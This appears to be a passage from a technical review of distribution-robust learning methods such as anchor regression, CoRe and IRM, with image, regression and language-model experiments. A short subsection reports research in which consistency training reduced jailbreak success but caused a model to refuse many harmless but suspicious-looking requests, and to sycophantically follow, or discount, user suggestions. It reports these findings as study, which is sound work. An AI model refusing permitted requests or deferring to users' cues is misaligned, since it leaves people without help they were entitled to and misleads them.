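where n_e is the number of observations in the environment. γ multiplies both terms, so a large γ also increases the weight on ordinary residual variance, and this partly cancels its effect. With 50 patients in every hospital, γ = 50 acts like a γ of about 25, and no setting acts like more than 50.

Subtracting an estimate of the second term removes the bias but makes the problem nonconvex. The CVaR version is more sensitive to noise, because a small, noisy hospital can enter the worst fraction by chance.

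### Directions missing from the training data

No reweighting of the training shifts can produce a direction that is absent from all of them. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* derives the best protection that any method could offer in this situation. The setting is

X = A + η, Y = Xβ + ξ,

where the shift A varies between environments and β contains the causal coefficients. The noise terms η and ξ have the same distribution everywhere, but a hidden confounder can make them correlated. Shifts affect Y only through X, and one training environment has no shift.

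The training data identify β only along the directions in which X shifted. In the other directions, many values of β fit the data equally well, each with a different amount of confounding. The paper therefore takes the worst case over both the possible shifts and every β that fits the training data.

Consider a single predictor X with variance 1 and the same mean in every training environment. Suppose that the OLS slope is 1 and the residual variance is 1. The causal coefficient β might be 1, with no confounding. It might also be 0, with the whole association due to a confounder, or even −1. If X later shifts by t, a model with coefficient b has an expected squared error of

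(β − b)²t² + (1 − b)² + 1.

If the analyst knows only that β lies between −1 and 1, the worst-case error of coefficient b is (1 + |b|)²t² + (1 − b)² + 1. OLS uses b = 1, and so does anchor regression at every γ, because the mean residuals are the same in all environments. Their worst-case error is 4t² + 1, compared with t² + 2 for a model that ignores X. At t = 2, the error is 17 for OLS and anchor regression and 6 for the model that ignores X. At t = 0.5, the best coefficient is 0.6, with a worst-case error of 1.80, compared with 2.00 for OLS.

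The general theorem has the same form. Let γ′ be the squared size of the shifts in unseen directions, and let R contain those directions. The worst-case risk is

γ′ · (C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + terms that the training data determine,

where C_ker is the largest possible length of the part of β that the training data leave open. No choice of b makes the bracket smaller than C_ker, so the risk of every method grows at least in proportion to γ′. Beyond a certain size of unseen shift, the best model gives no weight to the unseen directions, and for smaller shifts it only reduces that weight. Anchor regression is optimal in the limit where the unseen shifts vanish. For large ones, its worst-case risk grows faster than necessary, and so does that of OLS. In simulations with new directions, both had steeper error curves than the estimator built to minimise this worst case, which came close to the theoretical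 bound.

Ignoring a predictor can greatly increase the error, though. If β is in fact 1 in the example, OLS has an error of 1 after any shift, while the model that ignores X has an error of 6 at t = 2. The advice also depends on the limit placed on β, which the analyst has to supply. The paper limits only the length of β, so positive and negative effects are equally possible. If the analyst could rule out a negative effect, so that β lies between 0 and 1, the best coefficient at t = 2 would be 0.5, with a worst-case error of 2.25, compared with 6 for dropping the predictor.

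The causal coefficient would be safe here, because its error does not change when X shifts. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove that a predictor designed for a given set of changes to X has a worst-case risk no higher than that of the causal function, provided the real changes stay within the set. If the changes go outside it, the predictor can do worse than the causal function. But when the training data lack a direction, we cannot switch to the causal coefficient, because the data do not identify it in that direction.

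### Anchors measured with error

For a single anchor, *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* gives an exact formula for the protection lost to measurement error. Suppose A is a neighbourhood's income and W is a survey estimate, equal to A plus independent noise. Let ρ be the share of W's variance that comes from A. Using W in place of A then gives the protection of a smaller γ:

effective γ = 1 + (γ − 1)ρ.

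If half the variance of W is noise, γ = 5 has the same effect as γ = 3. In the original small model, with one confounded predictor and two environments, the coefficient would then be 1.40 instead of 1.29.

The formula follows from the penalty. With one anchor, the part of the squared residual that W predicts is E[RW]²/E[W²]. Independent noise leaves E[RW] equal to E[RA] but makes E[W²] larger than E[A²], so the penalty shrinks by the factor ρ but is still zero for the same coefficients. With unlimited data, measurement error therefore matters for a finite γ but not for an analyst who wants full invariance.

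The analyst can compensate exactly by raising γ only if they know ρ. With several anchors, there may be no single γ that works, because a value large enough for the noisiest anchor would overprotect against changes in the others.

With a second survey Z that has its own independent error, the penalty that restores the full guarantee is

E[RW] · E[RZ] / E[WZ].

Neither error contributes to any of the three averages, so the result is E[RA]²/E[A²], the penalty for the true anchor. If the surveys share an error, for instance because people understate their income in both, that error stays in E[WZ] and the penalty is again too small. With several anchors, every kind of variation in A must also affect both measurements.

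The same paper generalises anchor regression to shifts that the analyst can partly predict. The targeted version minimises the error under an expected mean and covariance for the new anchor values. The paper tests this on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities, leaving out one season at a time and using temperature as the anchor. The targeted version was given the mean and variance of temperature in the season left out. Cross-validation chose plain OLS in 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season. In the other nine, the mean squared error was 0.537 for OLS, 0.531 for anchor regression and 0.525 for the targeted version.

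These gains of 1% and 2% came with little risk, since the targeted version was never more than 0.001 worse than OLS. The experiment provides little evidence about the correction for measurement error. The added noise made up only 10% of the variance of each temperature measurement, and anchor regression scored 0.531 with or without the correction.

### Data without environment labels

Some datasets have no anchor, not even a noisy one, and no repeated objects for CoRe. An analyst can then use the artificial environments of Yang and colleagues. For each threshold s, they take the average squared error of the examples with predictions below s, subtract the overall average squared error, and multiply the difference by the fraction of examples with predictions below s. Their penalty is the average of the squares of these products over all thresholds. It is zero when the expected squared error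 is the same at every predicted value.

Writing τ for the strength of the penalty, they prove that

average squared error + τ × penalty = max over h of [squared error under reweighting h − ‖h‖²/(4τ)].

The reweighting h makes some predicted values more common and others rarer, and ‖h‖ measures how sharply the weights change from one predicted value to the next. The size of the shift has no fixed limit, but reweightings with larger ‖h‖ count for less, and raising τ weakens this discount. The identity is exact when negative weights are also allowed. For ordinary, nonnegative weights, the left side is an upper bound.

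This kind of reweighting leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged, so the theorem does not cover changes in how the predictors relate to the outcome. Protection against those changes depends on whether a large τ leads to the causal function. If the data are jointly Gaussian, the OLS residuals are independent of the predictors, so the penalty is zero at the OLS solution and the method returns OLS for every τ. A large τ then cannot lead to the causal function if that function differs from OLS.

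Yang and colleagues use noise with two separate peaks in their linear experiment to avoid the Gaussian case. X₁ causes Y with a coefficient of 2, and Y causes X₂. OLS had an error of 2.86 on familiar data and between 8.93 and 13.86 after three different changes to the equation for X₂. With a very strong penalty, the error was about 4.0 both on familiar data and after each change, which is about 40% higher than the OLS error on familiar data.

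A neural network did less well on a nonlinear version, where the causal function has an error of about 1 under every shift. With no penalty, the network's error was 0.50 on familiar data and 5.01 after the most harmful shift. The penalty that helped most against that shift reduced the error there to 2.30 but raised the error on familiar data to 1.46, so the network was worse than the causal function in both conditions. Stronger penalties moved it further from the causal function. The theory gives the rate at which τ should grow with the sample size but not its value, and an analyst without shifted data has little else to guide the choice.

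### Why nonlinear models need further assumptions

In the linear theorem, a shift adds the same amount to every residual, so the mean residual captures its effect. A nonlinear model doesn't have this property. If it contains X², shifting X by t changes that term by 2tX + t², which differs from patient to patient and depends on the noise in X.

A more basic obstacle is that the training data may not determine how an effect behaves outside their range. Suppose that the doses of a drug in the training data range from 0 to 10 mg and that blood pressure rises by one unit per milligram. Above 10 mg, blood pressure might keep rising at the same rate or level off. At 20 mg these two possibilities differ by 10 units, so any prediction is wrong by at least 5 units under one of them, however much data we collect between 0 and 10 mg.

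Christiansen and colleagues prove that prediction outside the training range is possible under three conditions:

- The training data identify the causal function within the range.
- Any two candidate functions that agree within the range agree everywhere.
- The changes to X either all preserve the confounder's original influence on X, or include at least one that removes it.

For sufficiently flexible models, the second condition is also necessary. Linear models satisfy it automatically, because two lines that agree on an interval are the same line. The anchor theorem can therefore cover shifts larger than those in training without an explicit assumption about extrapolation.

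The third condition matters even in linear models. If an intervention makes X depend on the confounder in a new way, the training data cannot rule out an arbitrarily large error for any coefficient except the causal one.

Christiansen and colleagues also propose NILE, a method that assumes the causal function continues as a straight line outside the training range. It uses an instrument to estimate the function inside the range and then extends it. Because it estimates the causal function, NILE is a nonlinear version of IV. It does not offer the intermediate protection that anchor regression gets from a finite γ.

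### A guarantee through learned features

Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, obtain intermediate protection by assuming that only the measured predictors involve nonlinearity. These predictors are a possibly nonlinear function of a few hidden quantities, while the hidden quantities and the outcome follow a linear structural causal model. They model shifts as additions to the hidden quantities or the outcome.

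Their method has two steps. First, a neural network compresses the predictors into a few numbers from which a second network can reproduce the distribution of the original data. The training also pushes these numbers towards a Gaussian distribution within each environment. Second, DRIG, the method that penalises excess loss relative to a reference environment, fits a linear predictor with these numbers as inputs.

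The first step can recover the hidden quantities only up to an affine map, so it may rescale them, mix them or add constants. This does not matter for the second step. If the network returns 2Z + 3 instead of Z, halving the coefficient and changing the intercept gives the same predictions. The DRIG objective therefore still equals the worst-case risk over the same set of shifts.

A further theorem states that no other function of the predictors, linear or not, has a lower worst-case risk. It requires the noise and shifts to have elliptical distributions, for which the best prediction of one variable from the others is linear. The theorem also restricts how the average shift can affect the outcome.

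Recovering the hidden quantities is the hard part. The available recovery theorems require, for example, that these quantities follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the function producing the measurements is piecewise linear. The optimality theorem also assumes that the predictors have unbounded support, so unlimited data would include examples at any distance from the centre. A finite sample contains very few examples far from the centre, so the network has to extrapolate there, as any other network would.

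Sola and colleagues simulated ten measurements of two hidden quantities in five environments with 2,000 observations each. Their method had a lower error on shifted data than ordinary neural-network training or IRM, even when the test data violated the elliptical assumption. IRM did worse than ordinary training, which they attribute to the limited size of the shifts. The simulation followed their structural model, so it tests the two-step procedure under favourable conditions.

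### Using the penalty without the theorem

An analyst can still apply the anchor penalty to a nonlinear model, as anchor boosting does with decision trees, but Londschien notes that the guarantee against shifts would then need a separate proof.

Neural networks train on small batches of data. If a batch contains only three patients from a hospital, the estimate of that hospital's mean residual is mostly noise. Drawing a fixed number of patients from every hospital helps, but it requires large batches when there are many hospitals.

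Outcomes that are not plain numbers need a different kind of residual. For example, if a patient is still alive when a study ends, the survival time is unknown, so the prediction cannot be subtracted from it. Londschien describes how Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2022) extend anchor regression to ordered categories and censored outcomes by using score residuals, which come from the slope of the log-likelihood. For a yes-or-no outcome in logistic regression, the score residual is the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability.

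Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, use the data transformation behind anchor regression to create extra training examples for neural networks. They group similar examples, treat the groups as anchors and transform the data with several values of γ. The new examples can lie outside the original range, which Christiansen and colleagues see as a theoretical advantage of data augmentation in general. But the transformation moves X and Y together along a straight line, so it gives new examples the wrong outcomes where the true relation curves strongly.

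## Image experiments with a shift built in by the researchers

Photographs rarely come with a record of what changed between training and use, so researchers often create the change themselves to test a penalty. They add a false cue to the training images, for example by lowering the picture quality whenever a person wears glasses. The cue is still present in test set 1 but reversed in test set 2, where the people without glasses have the low-quality pictures. Researchers can then measure how much the penalty raises error on test set 1 and lowers it on test set 2, compared with ordinary training.

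Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used this design for most of their CoRe experiments. They trained small convolutional networks, which scan an image with layers of learned filters, on face pictures of 64 by 48 pixels. Each result is an average over five runs. The pooled network had the same architecture and the same kind of ridge penalty as the CoRe network, so the methods differed only in the CoRe penalty. Networks of this size are now very outdated, and their error rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of a modern classifier.

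### Faces, stick figures and elephants

The faces come from CelebA, a public collection with several photographs of many of the people. In the first task, the network classified whether a person was wearing glasses. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the pictures with glasses to a JPEG quality of about 30 and left the others alone. People can barely see the difference, but the pooled network relied on it so heavily that its predictions on test set 2 were worse than guessing. Each CoRe group consisted of photographs of the same person, all with glasses.

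The second task is to tell men from women. Most men in the training pictures wear glasses and most women do not, but in test set 2 every woman wears glasses and no man does. The third task is to tell adults from children in drawings of stick figures. The core feature is height, but in the training drawings the children also move while the adults stand still. Test set 2 contains adults who move a lot.

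In the fourth task, the network distinguishes elephants from horses, and the cue is the elephants' grey colour. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen added greyscale copies of 250 elephant pictures and grouped each copy with its original. In test set 2, the horses are grey and the elephants reddish brown.

| Task and planted cue | Training images (grouped) | Test set 1, pooled → CoRe | Test set 2, pooled → CoRe | Price (points) | Gain (points) |
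|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses; picture quality | 20,000 (5,000) | 2% → 13% | 65% → 28% | 11 | 37 |
| Man or woman; glasses | 16,982 (500) | 2.00% → 5.85% | 38.54% → 24.07% | 3.85 | 14.47 |
| Child or adult; movement | 20,000 (50 pairs) | 3% → 4% | 41% → 9% | 1 | 32 |
| Elephant or horse; colour | 1,850 (250) | 24% → 30% | 52% → 30% | 6 | 22 |

In every row, the penalty raises accuracy on shifted data by more than it lowers accuracy on familiar data, but the size of the drop varies a lot. The drop is smallest for the stick figures, where height is easy to see and the paired images differ in little except movement. Two photographs of the same celebrity differ in pose, lighting, background and expression as well as quality, and the penalty discourages the network from using any of these.

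A second version of the picture-quality experiment supports this explanation. When each pair consisted of the same photograph at two levels of compression, CoRe's error on test set 2 was 13%, compared with 28% for pairs of different photographs. The pooled network also trained on the extra copies but did no better than before. All the copies showed people with glasses at low quality, so they repeated the false association. CoRe could learn from the same copies because it also used the information about which pictures belonged together.

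The network also had to extrapolate, since no pair included an uncompressed picture. It learned from small differences between compressed pictures and then had to ignore the larger difference between compressed and uncompressed ones. The elephant experiment required similar extrapolation, from nearly grey and fully grey animals to reddish-brown ones.

A network that ignored the cue should have roughly the same error on both test sets. This holds for the elephants but not for the faces, although the elephant error of 30% is poor for a choice between two animals. In a further experiment, pictures with glasses were brighter than those without, and 2,000 of the 20,000 training images were in groups. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe CoRe's performance there as "hardly affected" by the reversal, but its error was 6% on test set 1 and 25% on test set 2. The pooled network did better on test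 set 1 but badly on test set 2. CoRe reduced the network's reliance on brightness but did not eliminate it.

### Which pairs matter

The controls indicate that CoRe's benefit came mostly from knowing which pictures show the same person, rather than from penalties generally making a network less extreme. In the gender task, penalising the overall variance of the predictions, or their variance within each class, did not reduce the error on test set 2 at any strength. In the brightness experiment, CoRe kept much less of its advantage over pooled training when the grouped pictures showed different people of the same class.

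The mix of classes among the grouped pictures matters as well. In the gender task, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen raised the share of men among the 500 grouped pictures from 50% to 100%:

| Share of men among grouped pictures | Test set 1, pooled → CoRe | Test set 2, pooled → CoRe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00% → 5.85% | 38.54% → 24.07% |
| 90% | 2.00% → 7.74% | 47.64% → 30.63% |
| 100% | 1.93% → 10.11% | 49.41% → 35.68% |

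With only men in the groups, CoRe lost more accuracy on familiar data and improved accuracy less under the shift. This may be because a flexible network can learn to ignore glasses on men and still use them on women. The pooled network, which doesn't use the groups, also got worse on test set 2, so the change in the training pictures explains part of the decline. CoRe still reduced the error by 28% in the last row.

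Very few groups can be enough when the style is simple. The stick-figure results were about the same with 50, 500 and 2,000 grouped examples, but erratic with 20. This fits the theorem on strong shifts.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tested whether better features would make the penalty unnecessary. They took features from Inception V3, a much larger network already trained on a big photo collection, and fitted a logistic regression to them for the gender task. Without the penalty, the error on test set 2 was still 30.29%. CoRe lowered it to 21.70%, again a relative reduction of 28%, while the error on test set 1 rose only from 5.53% to 5.85%. Pretraining had made the features robust to some changes, but not to a change in the link between glasses and gender.

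One experiment had no planted cue. Each training set contained about 290 photographs of only ten people, so accidental patterns, such as darker backgrounds behind people with glasses, could mislead the network. Across five such sets, the error of pooled training ranged from 18% to 26%, and CoRe reduced it by 9% to 29% in relative terms. But 2,766 other labelled photographs were used to choose the strength of the penalties, and an analyst who had that many would do better to train on them.

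CoRe can also save work when the analyst knows which change to expect. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen added rotated copies of some training images of handwritten digits and grouped each copy with its original. Grouping always gave a lower error on rotated test digits than adding the same copies ungrouped.

### The same penalty against deliberate attacks

An adversarial image has been altered slightly, often imperceptibly, by an attacker to make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposes a defence almost identical to CoRe. During training, the method generates an adversarial version of each image and penalises the squared difference between the network's logits for the original and the altered version. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so this is the CoRe penalty for groups of two with a different λ.

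On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attacker knew all the network's weights and could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels. Training on adversarial images without the pairing penalty gave 3.9% accuracy under attack, and Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% with it.

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the networks the inventors had released. The attack changes an image step by step, each time in the direction that most helps the attacker. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the inventors' own code reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the networks predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. The inventors accepted this result but replied that their published figures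 came from other, unreleased networks.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the penalty sometimes made the loss bumpier around an image. An attacker then needs more steps to find a harmful change, but the change still exists. In the original paper, Kannan and colleagues had also paired randomly chosen images, usually of different classes, and were surprised that this gave high robustness on two simple datasets. That result now looks like a warning. Random pairs contain no information about which changes a network should ignore, so something other than invariance must have produced the improvement.

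A natural shift does not depend on the fitted network. If photographs from a new camera are brighter, a network that depends less on brightness will usually make fewer errors. But an attacker inspects the fitted network and searches all of an image's pixels for any remaining weakness, so making the network less sensitive on average may not help. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's gains under planted shifts are not evidence that a penalty like theirs can defend against attacks. They leave that question open and describe the evidence on logit pairing as mixed.

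### Coloured digits

The standard test for IRM and V-REx is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flip 25% of the labels at random, so even a model that recognises every digit matches the label only 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

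The label noise is what makes the colour attractive. On average the colour is right 85% of the time in training, so a network that minimises its training error will prefer it to the shape. Without the noise, the shape alone would predict the label perfectly and the colour would add nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
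| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised accuracy in the test environment by about 50. Its test accuracy came within about six points of that of a network given no colour information.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that V-REx performs about as well as IRM when its penalty replaces IRM's in the same code. The design suits V-REx because label noise is 25% in both training environments, so a rule based on shape has the same loss in both. A rule based on colour is wrong 20% of the time in one and 10% in the other. Anchor regression would gain almost nothing here, because the classes and colours are about equally common in both environments and the mean residuals of an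 ordinary model are therefore already close to zero.

The same paper tests three variants in which some classes, digits or colours are more common in one environment than in the other. V-REx did better than IRM in all three. In the most unbalanced versions, IRM never beat chance and V-REx beat chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials, so neither method was reliable there.

IRM's success also depends on careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that IRM's settings on Colored MNIST came from a random search over 50 trials, which selected a penalty weight of about 91,257, applied after 190 warm-up steps. *DivIL* (2025) uses the same values for both IRM and V-REx. An analyst with a new dataset must find their own settings without seeing the test environment.

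Ordinary validation favours the wrong models. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) found that, on Colored MNIST, models with higher validation accuracy had lower accuracy in the new environment, because the easiest way to score well on validation data is to use the colour. Kamath and colleagues found that choosing an IRM model by its performance in the training environments would select one that did notably worse in the test environment than a predictor that ignores the image. They also trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the noise levels of their two-feature counterexample, and IRM failed much as it had in their theoretical analysis.

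In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, IRM's results on two variants of Colored MNIST depended on the optimiser, as they had in the paper's regression task. With a simple penalty method, the loss was 0.69 in both training and testing, which is the loss of a model that gives each class a probability of 50%. With another optimiser, the test loss was 0.69 on the first variant and 0.47 on the second. Ordinary training had test losses of 1.44 and 0.73, and the reference model had 0.58 and 0.24. IRM therefore had a lower loss than ordinary training on the first variant even though it did no better than chance, because confident wrong predictions raise the loss more than 50% predictions do.

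*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) gives a reason for these difficulties. In a problem with only two features, both the IRM and the V-REx objectives often increase along the path from the ordinary solution to the invariant one, so an optimiser that only moves to lower values can get stuck before reaching the invariant solution.

Changing the environments can also remove the benefit. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on a different coloured-digit dataset with two colours per class. In one version, the colours of each class appeared in the ratio 60:40 in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. IRM did no better than ordinary training in any version, even though a network given only grey images worked perfectly.

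### Tests on newer models

The closest recent tests of within-group penalties are on language models. In consistency training, the "object" is a question, and its two versions differ only in a cue, such as a remark that the user prefers answer A. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to the version with the cue as they had responded to the one without it. One of their methods matches the words of the answer. The other is closer to CoRe because it penalises the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the two versions.

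With either method, Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, resisted wrong suggestions on about 80% of questions, up from 67.8%. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test without suggestions rose slightly, from 81.4% to 82.3% with one method and 83.3% with the other. On the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching the answers raised resistance from 86.0% to 89.2% but lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 89.1%. Matching the activations raised resistance by less than a percentage point and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

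Irpan and colleagues also trained models to ignore jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching the answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on another test, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. They attribute part of this drop to how they selected the final model, since milder settings led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

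In the experiments on suggestions, the loss of accuracy looks close to zero partly because they tested accuracy without any suggestion, whereas test set 1 in the CoRe design keeps the cue while it is still informative. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, filled this gap by including correct suggestions. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four consistency methods. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. A model that had been wrong became less likely to accept the right answer from a user who knew it.

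Gupta and colleagues also moved the cue, which had always come before the question in training. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods, which match activations and attention patterns, removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. CoRe has the same limitation with style features that never vary within a group. Gupta and colleagues then used one of the other methods to train with cues in four positions, and this protected both models against cues at the end of the prompt. On Llama, however, the protection was only half as strong for cues at the beginning.

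These language models are no longer among the most capable, and the two that Gupta and colleagues used were small even at the time. The results still show that the idea works on models far larger than the networks in the CoRe paper, and that it loses useful information there too.

There is evidence that newer image features still encode misleading backgrounds, but none that a CoRe penalty would solve this problem. CLIP is a model that learns from pictures and their captions. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) removed the components of its features that represent the background and tested the result on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs land birds and water birds with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy in the worst combination of bird and background improved by 22.6%, so pretraining on captions had evidently not stopped the model from using the background.

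### From planted shifts to real ones

When researchers build in the shift themselves, they can show that a penalty does what its theory predicts, because they know the cue and control everything else. The picture-quality experiment is the clearest case, since both networks trained on the same copies and only the network given the pairing information learned to rely less on compression.

Whether the penalty is worth using depends on how often the cue fails. If future pictures are a mix of test sets 1 and 2, the errors in the table imply that CoRe has the lower average error once the share from test set 2 exceeds about 23% for picture quality, 21% for gender, 3% for the stick figures and 21% for the elephants. With the Inception V3 features, the threshold for gender is about 4%. The experiments don't show how large that share would be in practice, because the researchers set it to 0% in test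 set 1 and 100% in test set 2.

The researchers also choose how strong the planted cue is. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compressed the pictures to an average quality of 50 instead of 40, the pooled network's results changed greatly. They suggest that image quality may no longer have predicted glasses well enough for the network to use it. A weaker cue leaves less for any penalty to correct, and a complete reversal of the cue is about the most favourable case for a penalty.

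Outside the laboratory, researchers may not know which cue causes a model's errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined CLIP's errors on the CounterAnimals benchmark and found that they came mostly from changes in viewpoint and scale, and from confusion between similar animals. The benchmark attributes them mainly to unusual backgrounds, but a method that perfectly removed the background's influence would have left most of them in place.

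## Tests on bike rentals, gene expression, taxi trips and climate data

When a dataset has no artificial shift, researchers have to find a natural one. They hold out a block of days, a human tissue or a group of climate models, fit the model on the rest and measure its error on the held-out part. A random split of hourly bike rentals would not test the model under a shift, because hours from the same rainy day would end up in both the training and test sets.

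Anchor regression should reduce error most on the worst days and may increase it on ordinary ones, so its effect may barely show in the average error. Some of the studies therefore also report a measure of the larger errors, such as the 90% quantile across days, which is the level that the error stays below on nine days out of ten.

These tests are closer to real use than photographs with a reversed cue, but they are still fairly weak evidence. The methods' developers ran most of them. The models may train on hundreds of days or zones, but they are tested on only a few new conditions, such as five blocks of time, one month or three climate models. Most of the gains are also modest.

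### Bad days for bike rentals

Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, "feeling temperature", humidity and wind speed, using 17,379 hourly counts from 2011 and 2012. They first took the square root of the counts. They also removed the effects of weekdays, working days and holidays, because a shift intervention makes no sense for such categories.

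The anchor was the date, so each day was an environment with up to 24 observations. The two years were divided into five consecutive blocks of nearly five months. Each block served once as the test set for a model trained on the other four, and the results were averaged.

As γ rose, the error on bad days fell and the error on good days rose slightly, as the theory predicts. The best γ for the 90% quantile was about 2, which reduced that quantile by about 10% compared with OLS. For the 5% quantile, which describes the best days, the best γ was about 0.35. The chi-squared formula, which assumes Gaussian data, gives 2.71 and 0.004, so it is roughly right for the 90% quantile but far off for the 5% quantile.

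The 10% gain is somewhat overstated, because Rothenhäusler and colleagues picked the best γ on the same held-out blocks they used to measure it. OLS is the case γ = 1, so the best γ could hardly have done worse than OLS. They chose only one number, using about 730 days of data, so the bias is probably small.

A more important limitation is that the forecasting model's predictors include neither the hour of the day nor recent rentals, so only the weather can make its forecasts for the middle of the night differ from those for rush hour. A company that had to move bikes around the city would use both predictors. Doing so might remove some of the differences between days and part of the penalty's advantage.

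Large errors on a given day may also come from noise rather than a distribution shift. Londschien and colleagues point out that the largest errors occur in the most shifted environments only if all environments are equally noisy. If rentals on some days are simply erratic, raising γ does not help.

### A recipe for choosing γ

The cross-validation that Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend for choosing γ has four steps:

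1. Choose the quantile of the error that matters, such as 90%.
2. Divide the data into folds, keeping all observations from the same anchor level (here, the same day) together.
3. For each fold and each candidate γ, fit the model on the other folds, compute the average squared error for every day in the fold, and take the chosen quantile of these daily errors.
4. Average the quantile over the folds and choose the γ that gives the lowest average.

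A forecaster who cares about typical days would choose a low quantile in step 1 and probably end up with a γ below 1, while one who has to avoid very large errors would choose a high quantile.

The procedure assumes that future days will differ from past days in much the same way as past days differ from one another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues expect the direction and strength of shifts to change somewhat between training and use, so they advise against simply letting γ go to infinity.

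Choosing γ this way also requires many anchor levels. A fold of the bike data contains about 146 days, so roughly 15 lie above the 90% quantile. A fold with two hospitals has no meaningful 90% quantile, which is one reason why γ is harder to choose for hospitals. To get an unbiased estimate of the final error, the analyst needs a further block of data that was not used to choose γ.

### Associations that recur in other tissues

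Rothenhäusler and colleagues also tested whether anchor regression finds associations that also hold in other data. They used data from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, which measured the activity of 12,948 genes in tissue samples from 714 people who had died. In each of the 13 tissues with more than 300 samples, they predicted one gene's activity from that of all the others, and did this for 200 randomly chosen genes.

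Tissue, the obvious choice of anchor, would have had no effect because the data had been normalised so that every gene averages zero in every tissue, which makes the mean residuals zero whatever the coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead used other information about the samples within a tissue: sex, the genotyping platform, summaries of genetic ancestry and other genotype differences, and PEER factors, which are estimates of hidden influences on gene activity. They admit that the PEER factors are not strictly outside variables, because these are computed partly from the gene data.

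They compared two rankings of the associations in a tissue. The first used the size of the coefficient in a lasso fit after regressing out the anchor (γ = 0). The second used the coefficient's smallest size as γ goes from 0 to 1. Suppose gene A has a coefficient of 0.30 at γ = 0 but only 0.05 at γ = 1, and gene B has 0.15 throughout. The lasso ranks A first, while the anchor ranking puts B first because B's association does not depend on how one treats the anchor.

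For each ranking, they counted how many of the top associations (up to 20) in one tissue were also among the top ones in another. Both rankings had more overlap than random guessing, and the anchor ranking had the most.

These results support using anchor stability as a screening tool, but they do not show that anchor regression protects against shifts. The main comparison never uses a γ above 1, the range where anchor regression protects more than OLS does. It also measures which associations recur, not how well a model predicts. The lasso explained an average of 37% of the variance in new samples from the same tissue, but its average R² in a different tissue was slightly negative, which is worse than predicting the mean. Rothenhäusler and colleagues do not report whether anchor regression predicted any better.

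The other tissues are also less new as test data than they seem, because they largely come from the same people. The full dataset has 11,688 samples from 714 donors, or about 16 per donor. If an illness before death affected two genes throughout the body, their association could recur across tissues even if neither gene influenced the other.

Rankings based only on the coefficients at larger penalties (γ = 8 or γ = 16) also replicated well. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn, however, that whether these coefficients are scientifically meaningful depends on what the anchor represents.

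### The worst taxi zones

New York's taxi data suit CVaR anchor regression, with 261 pickup zones as environments. The method penalises the mean residuals in only the worst fraction α of environments. Londschien predicted the logarithm of the total amount paid for a trip from its distance and duration, the hour and weekday, the number of passengers, the type of fare and the method of payment. The training data were 6,033,360 yellow-taxi trips from July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic.

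Londschien did not hold out any zones. The test data differ from the training data in the month, so the penalty can help only if the differences between zones in July 2019 resemble the changes the pandemic brought. The error measures were the average error across zones and the average over the worst 10% of zones, both weighted by number of trips.

Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst zones at a similar average error for a linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network. Among fits with similar average errors, those with a smaller α also had lower errors throughout roughly the worst fifth of zones. No theorem covers the trees or the network, so their results are useful evidence that the penalty can work without one.

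Each batch used to train the neural network contained 32 trips from every zone, 8,352 in all, and Londschien corrected the squared mean residuals for the noise from having so few trips per zone. The network trained for 25 rounds with the penalty, and Londschien kept the version with the lowest error in the worst zones on July trips set aside for this purpose.

The comparison at equal averages uses the errors from April 2020, which nobody could have known in July 2019. It shows that a small α makes a better trade-off possible, but not that an analyst would have found the right α and γ in advance. The results cover a single month in a single city, and Londschien presents them as curves without tabulating the size of the gain.

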